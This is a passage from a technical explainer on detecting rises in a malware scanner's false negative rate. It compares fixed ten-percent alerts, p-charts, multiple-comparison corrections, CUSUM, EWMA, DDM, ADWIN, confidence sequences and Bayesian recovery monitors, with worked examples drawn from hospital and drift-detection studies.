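| 7 days | 13 | 6 | 12 days |
| 14 days | 14 | 5 | 9.5 days |
| 28 days | 15 | 9 | 5 days |
| 56 days | 14 | 4 | 14.5 days |

The 28-day baseline did best. The 56-day version probably did worse because reports often stayed high for months after an outbreak, which raised the baseline for the next one. When the researchers allowed only about one false alarm per 1,000 days, the 28-day baseline again detected the most outbreaks, 14 against 12 for each of the others. But the 7-day version detected four outbreaks within a week, compared with three for the 28-day version.

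With only 15 outbreaks, these differences come from a few events, and Watkins and colleagues did not test them for statistical significance. Other studies disagree about whether a longer baseline helps. *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* also found better detection with 28 days than with the usual seven. In New York City, *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* found that extending the baseline to 14 or 28 days made almost no difference to how closely it predicted daily counts, and kept the seven-day baseline.

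The scanner's misses follow a different pattern from disease reports, so none of these lengths transfers directly to it. An operator can run the same kind of test on the scanner's past data, comparing several baseline lengths at the same false alarm rate.

### Adjusting for case mix

The total FNR can rise because harder cases become more common. Suppose the scanner misses 2% of malicious programs and 32% of malicious documents:

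| | Programs | Missed | Documents | Missed | Total FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline week | 900 | 18 | 100 | 32 | 5.0% |
| Later week | 850 | 17 | 150 | 48 | 6.5% |

The alert fires in the later week, although the scanner is no worse at detecting either kind of file. To separate the two effects, the operator can calculate the FNR for each slice (a subset of cases monitored separately) and combine the results using the shares from the baseline period:

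Adjusted FNR = 0.9 × FNR for programs + 0.1 × FNR for documents

This gives 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5% in both weeks. The adjustment can also reveal a decline in the scanner's performance. If documents fall to 50 a week while the miss rate for programs doubles to 4%, the scanner misses 38 programs and 16 documents. The total FNR is 5.4%, just below the alert level, but the adjusted FNR is 6.8%.

NHS England and NHS Improvement describe a similar mistake in a practice scenario. A clinic began sending text reminders, and missed appointments fell. But over the same weeks, it had also started booking more high-risk patients, who were less likely to miss appointments anyway.

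*Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* measured how omitting such an adjustment affects false alarms. In simulations of monitors meant to give a false alarm about every 400 observations, the unadjusted versions gave one every 267 to 443, depending on the mix of cases. The adjusted versions stayed close to 400.

Each slice can also have its own baseline. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* did this for newborns with low Apgar scores, a measure of health just after birth. The baseline was 0.60% for first-time mothers and 0.29% for women who had given birth before. Separate charts can reveal changes that cancel out in the total. In an example from *Introducing qicharts2*, the combined infection count for six hospitals showed nothing unusual, while individual charts showed shifts at two of them. But a small rise that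 affects every slice is easier to see in the total because it has more data.

A malware family that did not exist in the baseline period has no weight in the adjustment formula, so the scanner could miss every file in it without changing the adjusted FNR. The operator therefore needs to watch the unadjusted rate as well and investigate any new slice that appears.

### Faults already present in the baseline

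A baseline is too high if something was already wrong when the operator measured it. Suppose a broken data field doubled the scanner's misses during four weeks of a 20-week baseline period. The average is then 60 misses a week, which gives a baseline of 6% and an alert level of 6.6%. After engineers repair the field, the FNR returns to 5% and would have to rise by 32% to reach the alert level.

NHS Education for Scotland advises freezing a baseline only when the chart for that period shows no sign of an unusual change. If there is such a sign and the operator has found the cause, the affected weeks can be left out. *Introducing qicharts2* warns against excluding points merely because they lie outside the limits. Removing every high week would make the baseline too low and cause false alarms later.

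Automatic filters offer less protection. One monitor that Rafael-Palou and colleagues tested gradually added live data to its reference, but only when it detected no drift. This keeps out large, sudden changes, but a decline too slow to be detected at each step can still enter the reference.

A stability check also cannot find a fault that was present throughout the period. If the scanner missed an unknown malware family every week, the chart would still look steady. Comparison with independent evidence may expose the problem. A live FNR far above the pre-release result needs an explanation before anyone freezes it as the baseline, and a second detector may find files that the first one always misses.

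If investigators discover much later that a fault in the scanner was letting through 20 additional malicious files a week all along, the corrected baseline is 70 misses among 1,020 positives, or 6.9%. The operator should relabel the old files, because otherwise the newly counted misses will look like a recent decline in performance. The 6.9% figure should be used only for comparison with the past. Once engineers have fixed the scanner, the alert needs a new baseline measured without the fault.

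## How often is a ten percent alert wrong?

Even if an operator knew the scanner's normal miss rate exactly, some alerts would be wrong by chance. Suppose the normal rate is 5%, all the labels are correct, and the operator judges each week separately. An alert set at 5.5% then gives a false alarm in about one in five weeks when the true rate hasn't changed. When the true rate has risen by ten percent, to 5.5%, the alert fails to trigger in slightly more than half of weeks.

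### Chance variation in one week

If the scanner has a 5% chance of missing each malicious file, independently of the others, the number of misses in a week follows a binomial distribution. *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?*, in NIST's statistics handbook, uses the same distribution for defective items in a random sample from a production line.

The variance for a single file is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Variances of independent events add up, so with n files and a miss rate of p:

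Standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 6.9 misses

The alert level of 55 is only five misses above the expected 50, less than one standard deviation. To get the exact chance of a false alarm, add up the binomial probabilities of 56 misses, 57 misses and so on:

P(more than 55 misses) = Σ C(1,000, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ for k = 56 to 1,000 = 21%

Here C(1,000, k) is the number of ways to choose k files out of 1,000. A 21% chance of a false alarm each week means about eleven a year. The average run length, which is the expected time until a monitor raises a false alarm when nothing has changed, is 4.8 weeks. A few long waits pull up this average, so the first false alarm comes within three weeks slightly more than half the time.

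If the alert fires at 5.5% or higher, instead of only above 5.5%, a week with exactly 55 misses also triggers it, and the chance of a false alarm rises from 21% to 25%.

If the true rate rises to 5.5%, the scanner misses 55 files in an average week, and the alert fires in 46% of weeks. If the rise lasts, the first alert comes after 2.2 weeks on average, compared with 4.8 weeks if the rate stays at 5%. An alert is therefore weak evidence of a rise. If the true rate is 5.5% in 10 weeks out of 100 and 5% in the other 90, the alert fires in about 5 of the 10 and 19 of the 90, so about four alerts in five are false.

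### A limit three standard deviations away

Factories and hospitals have long dealt with this problem by setting the limit according to the noise. The usual tool for a proportion is the p-chart, which plots the proportion in each period and marks limits three standard deviations from the baseline. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart*, a software guide, gives the formula for the upper limit, which for the scanner is:

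p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.05 + 3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) = 7.07%

That is 41% above the baseline. With 1,000 positives, the chart signals at 71 misses or more. The exact binomial chances of an alert in any one week are:

| True FNR | Change from baseline | Ten percent alert (56 or more misses) | p-chart limit (71 or more misses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | None | 21% | 0.23% |
| 5.5% | +10% | 46% | 1.9% |
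| 6.0% | +20% | 72% | 8.4% |
| 7.5% | +50% | 99% | 70% |
| 10.0% | +100% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

The p-chart gives a false alarm about once in eight years and almost always detects a doubling of the rate in the first week. But if the rate settles at 5.5%, it takes about a year on average to signal.

Mohammed (2008), in *Plotting basic control charts*, puts the chance of a false signal from three-standard-deviation limits at about 1 in 370 per point, assuming normally distributed data. That counts both limits, so the chance for the upper limit alone would be 1 in 740. The scanner's chance is higher than that, about 1 in 430, because the binomial distribution has a longer upper tail when misses are rare. Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, mention exact binomial limits as an alternative when the normal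 approximation is poor. They also cite a review of 1,488 charts used by 30 English hospital boards, only 6% of which showed any limits for chance variation.

### How many positives a reliable test needs

Neither rule detects a ten percent rise reliably from one week of data. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives the number of cases needed for a one-sided test, meaning one that looks only for a rise:

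n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the baseline rate and p₁ is the rate the operator wants to detect. As in the earlier comparison of two periods, the constants 1.645 and 0.842 set a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. Halving the gap between the two rates roughly quadruples the required sample size.

For a ten percent relative rise:

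| Baseline FNR | Rate to detect | Positives needed | Misses expected at baseline | Time at 1,000 positives a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 63,000 | 630 | 63 weeks |
| 5% | 5.5% | 12,100 | 610 | 12 weeks |
| 10% | 11% | 5,700 | 570 | 6 weeks |
| 20% | 22% | 2,500 | 510 | 2.5 weeks |

The number of positives varies by a factor of 25, but the number of misses stays between about 500 and 630. An operator can therefore count misses to judge roughly how much evidence there is. If a scanner has missed 50 files since the last check, that is too few to judge whether there has been a ten percent rise, however many files it examined.

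Larger rises take far less data to detect. With a 5% baseline, about 540 positives are enough to detect a rise to 7.5%, and about 150 are enough to detect a doubling. With these error rates, one week of 1,000 positives is enough to detect a rise to about 6.8%, or 36% above the baseline, but no smaller rise.

The 12,100 positives in the table give an 80% chance of detection only if the operator lowers the alert level to about 5.33%. If the alert stays at 5.5%, more data will nearly eliminate false alarms, but a true rate of 5.5% will still set off the alert only about half the time, because the measured rate is about as likely to fall below the true rate as above it. Operators who want to catch a ten percent rise therefore need to set the alert below that rise and collect enough data to support the lower level. They can collect twelve weeks of data for one large test, or use a method that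 adds up evidence every week.

### The same ten percent at other baselines and volumes

A company may apply one ten percent rule to all its classifiers, but the rule has different error rates for each of them:

| Baseline FNR | Labelled positives per period | Misses that set off the alert | False alarm | Ten percent rise caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 6 or more | 38% | 47% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 12 or more | 30% | 42% |
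| 5% | 1,000 | 56 or more | 21% | 46% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 221 or more | 5% | 48% |
| 5% | 10,000 | 551 or more | 1% | 49% |

Under the same policy, a team with 10,000 positives per period could reasonably investigate every alert, while a team with 100 would soon learn to ignore them. The p-chart avoids this by adjusting its limit to the noise. With 1,000 positives, that limit is 94% above a baseline of 1%, but 19% above a baseline of 20%. False alarms stay rare in both cases, but the size of rise the chart can catch varies.

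Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, found a similar effect in monitors that compare a model's inputs with reference data. He simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed. The population stability index, which firms commonly use with a fixed cut-off of 0.2, raised an alarm on all 30 days with daily batches of 50 cases, on about 12 days with batches of 150, and on none with batches of 300. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose cut-off depends on the amount of data, averaged less than one alarm in 30 days at every batch size.

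Checking more often also produces more false alarms. If the scanner's operator applied the 5.5% level every day, to about 143 positives, a false alarm would come on 42% of days, or about three times a week. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of detectors for industrial plants, similarly converts false-positive rates into false alarms per day for a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds. Over 2,880 decisions a day, a false-positive rate of 1% per decision produces about 29 false alarms, and a rate of 0.1% produces about three.

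Longer periods reduce false alarms but delay detection. Neuburger and colleagues calculated both effects for a p-chart with a 10% baseline and extra rules that react to runs of high or low points. With 30 patients per period, the chart gave a false alarm about every 2,190 patients and needed 270 patients on average to detect a rise to 15%. With 500 per period, false alarms were about 43 times rarer, at one every 94,500 patients, but detection took nearly four times as long, at an average of 1,000 patients.

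### When the noise is larger than binomial

These figures assume that files are independent and that the chance of a miss stays at 5% until something goes wrong. If either assumption fails, the weekly rate can vary more than the binomial formula predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. Laney explains in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)* that the underlying rate often varies from batch to batch or day to day.

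*Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*, a chapter on charts for healthcare, gives an example whose average is close to the scanner's baseline. Over 20 weeks, about 4.7% of patients in major English emergency departments waited more than four hours. With about 280,000 patients a week, the binomial standard deviation is 0.04 percentage points, but the actual standard deviation was 0.43 points, almost eleven times as large, and 16 of the 20 weeks fell outside the p-chart's limits. A ten percent alert would have fired in four weeks, although a chart that allowed for the ordinary variation between weeks showed nothing unusual.

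If the scanner's true miss rate also varied by 0.43 points from week to week, false alarms from the ten percent rule would rise from 21% to about 25% of weeks. With 10,000 positives a week, they would rise from 1% to about 15%. Labelling even more files would not bring them below about 12%, because more labels reduce the sampling error but not the variation in the miss rate itself.

A classifier can have extra noise for several reasons:

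- **Bursts of similar cases.** An attacker may send many near-copies of one file, and the scanner will tend to catch or miss them together. Suppose that all malicious files arrived in groups of ten identical copies. The operator would then have 100 independent results a week instead of 1,000. The ten percent alert would fire falsely in 38% of weeks, and the p-chart in 13%, or about once every eight weeks instead of once every eight years.
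- **Weekday patterns.** If the scanner missed 4% of malicious files from Monday to Friday and 7.5% at weekends, with equal volumes every day, its weekly average would still be 5%. A weekly alert would be unaffected, but a daily one would fire on most weekends unless they had their own baseline.
- **Label error.** Labelling mistakes add noise when their rate changes from week to week. If the share of misses that reviewers find typically varies by a tenth of its average, the standard deviation of the weekly count rises from 6.9 to about 8.5. A standard from ASTM (2023), an organisation that publishes technical standards, allows for misclassification when estimating the share of defective items, but only if the error rate is reliably known.

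Laney's remedy is to measure the extra variation and widen the limits accordingly. For each week, the analyst subtracts the average rate from the measured rate and divides by the binomial standard deviation. The analyst then averages the absolute differences between successive weeks' results and divides by 1.128, which converts the average difference into a standard deviation. This standard deviation is about 1 if the noise is purely binomial and larger if there is overdispersion. The analyst multiplies the width of the p-chart's limits by it to get the new limits.

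For the emergency departments, the factor is about 10.7, which puts the upper limit at 6.0%, or 27% above the average, even with 280,000 patients a week. The wider limits stop the false alarms, but a real ten percent rise also stays within them. If the extra variation has a cause that the operator can remove, such as changes in how reviewers label files, removing it keeps the alert more sensitive than widening the limits does.

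*A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory whose temperature charts had a nominal false-alarm chance of 0.27% per point, assuming normally distributed and independent averages. In practice, the charts would have stopped production far more often than the factory's existing rules did.

### Alerts on many slices

A separate alert for each slice can catch a fault that barely shows in the total. Suppose the scanner's 1,000 weekly positives fall into 20 slices of 50, each with a baseline miss rate of 5%. If misses in one slice double, total weekly misses rise only from 50 to 52.5.

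But each additional comparison is another opportunity for a false alarm. With a 1% chance of a false alarm in each of 20 independent slices, the chance of at least one in a given week is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

That is nine or ten weeks a year with at least one false alarm. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns of the same problem when hospitals run a separate chart for each model input.

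The ten percent rule doesn't work for slices this small. An average slice has 2.5 misses, so three are enough to set off the alert, and about nine of the 20 slices would trigger it in an ordinary week. Picking out the worst slice afterwards is also misleading, because in 54% of unchanged weeks at least one slice has six or more misses, an FNR of at least 12%. *meval* (2025), which describes a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, warns against choosing which subgroups to test after seeing the results.

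The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. If the operator accepts a 5% chance per week across all 20 slices, each slice gets 0.25%. For slices of 50 positives, the lowest limit that satisfies this is nine misses:

| Misses that set off a slice's alert | False alarm in one slice | False alarm in any of 20 | Rise to 10% caught | Rise to 20% caught |
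|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (ten percent rule) | 46% | Over 99.9% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 7 | 1.2% | 21% | 23% | 90% |
| 8 | 0.3% | 6% | 12% | 81% |
| 9 (Bonferroni) | 0.08% | 1.5% | 6% | 69% |

Raising the alert threshold from seven misses to nine cuts the weekly chance of a false alarm from 21% to 1.5%, but it also cuts the chance of catching a doubling in one slice from 23% to 6%. *meval* points out that testing every pair of subgroups can involve so many comparisons that corrected tests are likely to find nothing even where real differences exist.

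Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms but lowered sensitivity. The paper's detailed tables don't support this, because they show the same false-alarm counts with and without the correction and give no detection rates with it.

*meval* uses a slightly less strict version, the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It applies the full Bonferroni limit only to the slice with the strongest evidence, then divides by 19 instead of 20 for the next slice, and so on. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes as standard, limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It ranks the slices by strength of evidence and relaxes the limit further down the ranking, so it is more sensitive when several slices decline together. If only one slice has declined, that slice usually must meet the same limit as under Bonferroni.

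Giobergia and de Alfaro (2024), in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, monitored 192,099 overlapping subgroups in census data and raised an alarm if accuracy in any of them changed by five standard errors. This cut-off worked well in their experiments and is close to the 5.15 that a Bonferroni correction would require for a 5% overall risk of a false alarm. The method gave false alarms in 1.6% of the sequences without drift and missed 15% of the introduced changes. The Page–Hinkley test, applied only to overall accuracy, gave false alarms about as often but missed 26%. The researchers created the changes by flipping labels within a subgroup, so the experiment is evidence that such a strict limit can still catch large local faults, but it provides little evidence about rises of ten percent.

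## Does adding up evidence over time do better?

A weekly alert uses only that week's data. Suppose the scanner misses exactly 55 of 1,000 malicious files each week for twelve weeks. An alert that fires only above 5.5% never fires. Yet the total is 660 misses in 12,000 files, and the chance of at least that many at the baseline rate of 5% is below 1%.

A chart that adds up evidence from week to week detects a ten percent rise sooner than the p-chart when false alarms are rare. If both charts give a false alarm about once in eight years, the p-chart takes about a year on average to detect the rise, while the cumulative chart takes about 15 weeks. The advantage almost disappears when false alarms are frequent. At the ten percent alert's rate of one false alarm every 4.8 weeks, both methods detect the rise after about two weeks on average.

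### Why repeated tests eventually give a false alarm

Repeating an ordinary significance test as cases arrive is the simplest way to use more data, but each test raises the chance of at least one false alarm, just as alerting on more slices does. With 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level, that chance is 93%, and it approaches 100% as testing continues.

False alarms accumulate more slowly when each test uses all the data collected so far, because successive tests share most of their data. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, simulated series of 100 random values whose true average never changed. They ran a test at the 5% level after the 20th value and after every later one, 81 tests in all. At least one test gave a false alarm in 23% of simulations, compared with 98.4% for 81 independent tests.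 If data kept arriving indefinitely, the overlapping tests would also eventually give a false alarm.

Prati and de Faria found the same problem in monitors that check a classifier after every case. With a cut-off suited to a single check, a monitor gave a false alarm in 8% to 68% of unchanged streams, depending on how quickly it discounted old data. In one setting, they had to raise the cut-off from 11.8 to 20.8 to reduce the share of streams with a false alarm to 5% over 3,000 cases.

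Designers of continuous monitors therefore judge them by their average run length and average detection delay. A longer average run length normally means a longer delay.

With an average run length of one year, the chance of a false alarm within the first year is about 63%. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* therefore recommends setting the limit to give a chosen chance of a false alarm within a fixed number of cases. The analyst simulates many sequences of that length at the baseline rate and records the highest value the chart reaches in each. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, the limit is the value that only 5% of the sequences exceed.

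### How a CUSUM works

A CUSUM, or cumulative-sum chart, compares two explanations for the results. Suppose the operator wants to detect a doubling of the FNR, from p₀ = 5% to p₁ = 10%. A miss is twice as likely at 10% as at 5%, so it is evidence of a rise. A catch is slightly less likely, 90% instead of 95%, so it is weak evidence against one. Taking logarithms lets the chart add the evidence from each case:

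- Miss: log(0.10 / 0.05) = +0.693
- Catch: log(0.90 / 0.95) = −0.054

After each labelled positive, the chart updates its total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + log-likelihood ratio of the new case)

Starting from zero, ten cases might go like this:

| Case | Result | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Catch | −0.054 | 0 |
| 2 | Miss | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| 3 | Catch | −0.054 | 0.639 |
| 4 | Catch | −0.054 | 0.585 |
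| 5 | Catch | −0.054 | 0.531 |
| 6 | Miss | +0.693 | 1.224 |
| 7 | Catch | −0.054 | 1.170 |
| 8 | Miss | +0.693 | 1.863 |
| 9 | Catch | −0.054 | 1.809 |
| 10 | Catch | −0.054 | 1.755 |

The alert fires when the total passes a limit. For the scanner, a limit of about 6.5 gives an average run length of 52,000 positives, or one year. Even three misses in ten cases take the total less than a third of the way to the limit.

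It takes about 13 catches to cancel one miss, so the total breaks even at an FNR of about 7.2%. At a 5% FNR, there are 19 catches for every miss, and the total keeps falling back to zero. At 10%, there are nine, and it climbs by about 0.2 every ten cases.

The first case in the table shows why the formula includes a zero. Without it, good results would push the total below zero, to about −167 after ten normal weeks. If the FNR then doubled, the scanner would need to process about 8,100 more malicious files to bring the total back to zero.

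### How long detection takes

A standard formula estimates the delay when false alarms are very rare:

Delay ≈ log(average run length) / KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easy it is to tell the two rates apart. Here it equals the average amount that each case adds to the total after the rise, before any resets to zero:

KL = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀) + (1 − p₁) × log((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))

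For a doubling from 5% to 10%, the KL divergence is 0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054 = 0.0207. Dividing the natural logarithm of 52,000, which is 10.86, by this figure gives a delay of about 530 positives. For a rise to 5.5%, the KL divergence is only 0.000255 and the delay is about 42,500 positives. A rise one-tenth as large therefore provides only about one-eightieth as much evidence per positive.

These estimates are too long for the scanner, because the formula becomes accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. A better approximation uses two equations:

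Average run length ≈ (eᵇ − b − 1) / KL₀

Delay ≈ (b + e⁻ᵇ − 1) / KL₁

Here b is the chart's limit plus a small allowance for the last miss, which usually carries the total past the limit. KL₁ is the KL divergence defined above, and KL₀ is the same quantity with the two rates swapped. The operator solves the first equation for b and puts the result into the second. For an average run length of 52,000 positives:

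| Rise from 5% to | Simple formula | Better approximation | Time at 1,000 positives a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 42,500 positives | 7,300 positives | 7 weeks |
| 7.5% | 1,900 positives | 800 positives | 6 days |
| 10% | 530 positives | 280 positives | 2 days |

The last column uses the better approximation and assumes that labels arrive immediately.

For a given average run length, the CUSUM has the shortest possible average delay, or nearly so (Evans and G'Sell, 2021, *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*). An operator who wants to detect a ten percent rise in less than seven weeks therefore has to label more positives each week or accept more false alarms.

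Reducing false alarms slows detection here too. To lower the chance of a false alarm from 63% to 5% a year, the operator has to raise the limit. This increases the average delay in detecting a doubling of the false-negative rate from 280 to about 420 positives, and the delay for a ten percent rise from 7,300 to about 18,000.

The CUSUM is optimal only for the rise it was set up to detect, so the operator has to choose p₁ in advance. The following charts all have an average run length of 52,000 positives:

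| Chart set up to detect | Limit | Delay if the FNR rises to 5.5% | Delay if it rises to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rise to 5.5% | 2.8 | 7,300 positives | 580 positives |
| A rise to 10% | 6.5 | 16,000 positives | 280 positives |

The chart designed to detect a doubling is slow to detect a ten percent rise because the new rate, 5.5%, is below the chart's break-even rate of 7.2%. The total still tends to fall at that rate, so it passes the limit only after a chance run of false negatives. An operator can run both charts, but together they will give more false alarms than either chart alone.

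A CUSUM can't compensate for a lack of cases. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* simulated charts for German hospitals that treated 7, 42 or 105 relevant patients a year. Most had little chance of detecting a real decline within the year, and most of those for the smallest hospitals gave no alarm even when the odds of failure had tripled. A slice of the scanner's traffic with 50 positives a week would take almost six weeks to supply 280 positives.

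### A CUSUM on hospital data

*The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* tested the method on records from Southmead Hospital in Bristol. The outcome was a low Apgar score five minutes after birth, which 0.44% of 15,055 babies had from 2001 to 2004. The researchers then went through the 4,028 births of 2005 in order, as if monitoring them live, with separate charts for first-time mothers and other mothers. They set each chart to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a low score.

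Both charts signalled twice:

| | First-time mothers | Other mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Average births to a false alarm | 1,730 | 3,500 |
| Average births to detect the rise | 710 | 1,460 |
| Births monitored in 2005 | 1,966 | 2,062 |
| Signals at birth number | 755 and 1,387 | 393 and 811 |
| Low scores before the first signal | 7 in 755 (0.93%) | 4 in 393 (1.02%) |
| Low scores between the signals | 6 in 632 (0.95%) | 4 in 418 (0.96%) |
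| Low scores after the second signal | 3 in 579 (0.52%) | 3 in 1,251 (0.24%) |

The year ended with 27 low scores, about ten more than expected at the baseline rate. If the true rate had stayed at 0.44%, a total that high would occur by chance about one year in forty. So the rate probably did rise, and the charts signalled it well before an annual report could have.

The four signals are weaker evidence. With these average run lengths, the two charts together would give about 1.7 false alarms on average over the same number of births, and four or more in roughly one year in ten. The researchers analysed the records afterwards, so the hospital could not have acted on the signals, but the rate still fell slightly below its baseline after the second signal on each chart. The rise was therefore either temporary or partly due to chance.

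The researchers chose a low limit of 1 because they considered missed declines more serious than false alarms. A limit of 1.5 would have lengthened the average run length for first-time mothers from 1,730 to 4,420 births, and the average delay from 710 to 1,300 births.

### EWMA, DDM and ADWIN

Several other methods also combine evidence over time:

| Method | What it assumes | What the operator sets | What it usually tracks |
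|---|---|---|---|
| EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) | Independent cases and a known baseline | How quickly old cases lose weight, and the limit | Any rate the operator chooses |
| DDM (Drift Detection Method) | Independent cases and an error rate that doesn't rise unless something changes | Limits for a warning and an alarm | Total error |
| ADWIN (adaptive windowing) | Independent cases with values in a fixed range | How strong the evidence of a change must be | Total error |
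| Confidence sequence | Independent cases with values in a fixed range | The rise to tolerate, and the total chance of a false alarm | Any average error, including the FNR |

An EWMA chart keeps a running average in which older cases gradually lose weight. If x is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, then:

New average = α × old average + (1 − α) × x

With α = 0.999, the average is about as precise as a sample of 2,000 positives, and a limit three standard deviations above the baseline is 6.46%. If the FNR doubles, the expected average reaches this limit after about 350 positives. If the FNR rises only to 5.5%, the expected average never reaches it. Raising α to 0.9999 lowers the limit to 5.46%, and the expected average then reaches it after about 26,000 positives at an FNR of 5.5%. However, if the FNR doubles, reaching the limit takes about 970 positives instead of 350. Random variation can make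 an alert come earlier or later.

Prati and de Faria use this kind of average and recommend updating it only when a positive arrives. If harmless files also reduce the weight of old results, the average depends partly on how common malware was in each period.

DDM keeps a running error rate and its standard deviation. It records the point at which their sum was lowest and normally gives an alarm when the sum rises three standard deviations above the error rate at that point. Because the running rate includes every result since the start, a long normal period dilutes new errors. If an operator applied DDM to the scanner's positives and the FNR doubled after a normal year, DDM would need about 2,100 positives to give an alarm, compared with 280 for the CUSUM.

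ADWIN avoids this dilution by changing how much history it uses. It keeps a window of recent results and compares the older and newer parts at many split points. When the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older one. This works well for sudden changes of unknown size. But the window is a rolling baseline, so soon after ADWIN detects a rise, the higher rate becomes the new baseline.

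Operators usually apply DDM and ADWIN to total error, which can hide a rise in misses. They can apply either method to positives alone, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, and it will then track the FNR. Prati and de Faria tested both versions of DDM on simulated streams of 1,000 to 3,000 cases:

| Version of DDM | Detected a 20-point fall in recall | False alarm in an unchanged stream |
|---|---|---|
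| Total error | 41% | 6.5% |
| Positives and negatives separately | 79% | 21% |

Both versions used default settings, so the higher detection rate may come partly from more frequent alarms. The stronger argument for separate monitoring is that total-error DDM can give false alarms when only the share of positives changes. For a classifier that caught 90% of positives and correctly passed 70% of negatives, such a change increased the chance of a false alarm by up to 70 percentage points.

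Monitoring the two groups separately still requires enough positives. In the same simulations, a different monitor that did this detected a 20-point fall in recall in 19% of runs with about 25 positives after the change, and in 85% of runs with about 250.

### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid if the analyst calculates it once, at a planned time. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of wider intervals, updated as data arrive. There is a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true value, so the operator can check after every case and stop at any time.

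Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use confidence sequences to monitor classifiers. Their method calculates an upper bound for the baseline error rate and continually updates a lower bound for the current rate. For a relative threshold of ten percent, the alert fires when:

Lower bound for current rate > 1.1 × upper bound for baseline rate

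If the operator allows a 2.5% chance of error for each bound, the chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 5%, however long monitoring continues. The test assumes independent cases, but the operator does not have to predict the size of the rise. The test also allows for error in the baseline, which a basic CUSUM treats as exact.

This protection makes the alert slow to react to small rises. With a 20-week baseline for the scanner, the upper bound on the baseline FNR is about 5.3%, and allowing a ten percent rise above that gives a threshold of about 5.8%. The alert goes off only when the lower bound for the current rate exceeds this threshold, so a true FNR of 5.5% would almost never trigger it. An operator who wants to catch a ten percent rise should set the tolerated rise well below ten percent.

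Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on total error, among other measures, but not on the FNR. In one experiment, they trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits, then gave it either clean or distorted images in batches of 50. They set the alert for a 10% increase in error and repeated the test 50 times in each setting. Clean images showed no decline. Among the distortions, only shifting the digits within the image consistently reduced accuracy enough to set off the alert, although to a person this looks less serious than blurring the digits or drawing over them. So the method could avoid raising an alert for changes that did little harm.

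If the error rate changes over time, the method tracks the average since monitoring began. If the scanner runs normally for a year and its FNR then doubles, the average takes about 5,800 more positives to reach 5.5%. One remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any test does. If each test has a chance δ of ever giving a false alarm, the average run length is at least 1/δ. For the scanner's target of one false alarm per 52,000 positives, δ would be 1/52,000. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents another method for detecting a change partway through monitoring. With this method, the average delay before detection is shorter for larger increases in error.

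### Has the classifier recovered?

After an alarm, engineers may repair the scanner while it stays in use. The operator then needs to know whether the FNR is back to normal. A CUSUM that detects only rises can't show this, because a total of zero means only that there is no current evidence of a rise.

*Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (Ross, 2026) calculates the probability that a process is currently acceptable and updates it with each observation. The method needs data from a normal period and an assumption about what faults look like. An alert fires when the probability falls below a threshold, which Ross sets by simulation, aiming for about one false signal in 200 normal observations.

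Ross compared the Bayesian monitor with an established chart in 1,000 simulations of equipment whose failure rate suddenly quadrupled. The Bayesian monitor detected the change after an average of 6.5 observations, compared with 8.2 for the established chart, and gave fewer false signals. When the equipment failed, recovered and failed again, the Bayesian monitor was still faster but gave more false signals, 0.54 per simulation compared with 0.37. It detected the recovery after about 4.6 observations.

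The results depended heavily on the initial data and assumptions. The delay rose from 6.6 to 17.2 observations when the monitor had five normal observations instead of 50 and started with an inaccurate estimate of the normal rate. In a test where the failure rate fell instead of rising, the monitor missed the first change in 77% of simulations, because Ross had set it up on the assumption that the rate would rise.

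A further simulation is closer to the scanner's problem. Inspectors checked batches of 500 items as the share of defective items rose gradually from 1% to 4%, and Ross treated anything above 2% as unacceptable. The monitor was already signalling when the rate crossed 2%, or began to signal almost immediately afterwards. But it had also started an average of about 1.6 separate signals before that point. Some of those came while the rate was already rising, so they could have been useful warnings, but the delay was near zero partly because the monitor tends to signal early. After the rate returned to an acceptable level, the monitor took about 12 batches to detect the recovery.

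### When successive cases are related

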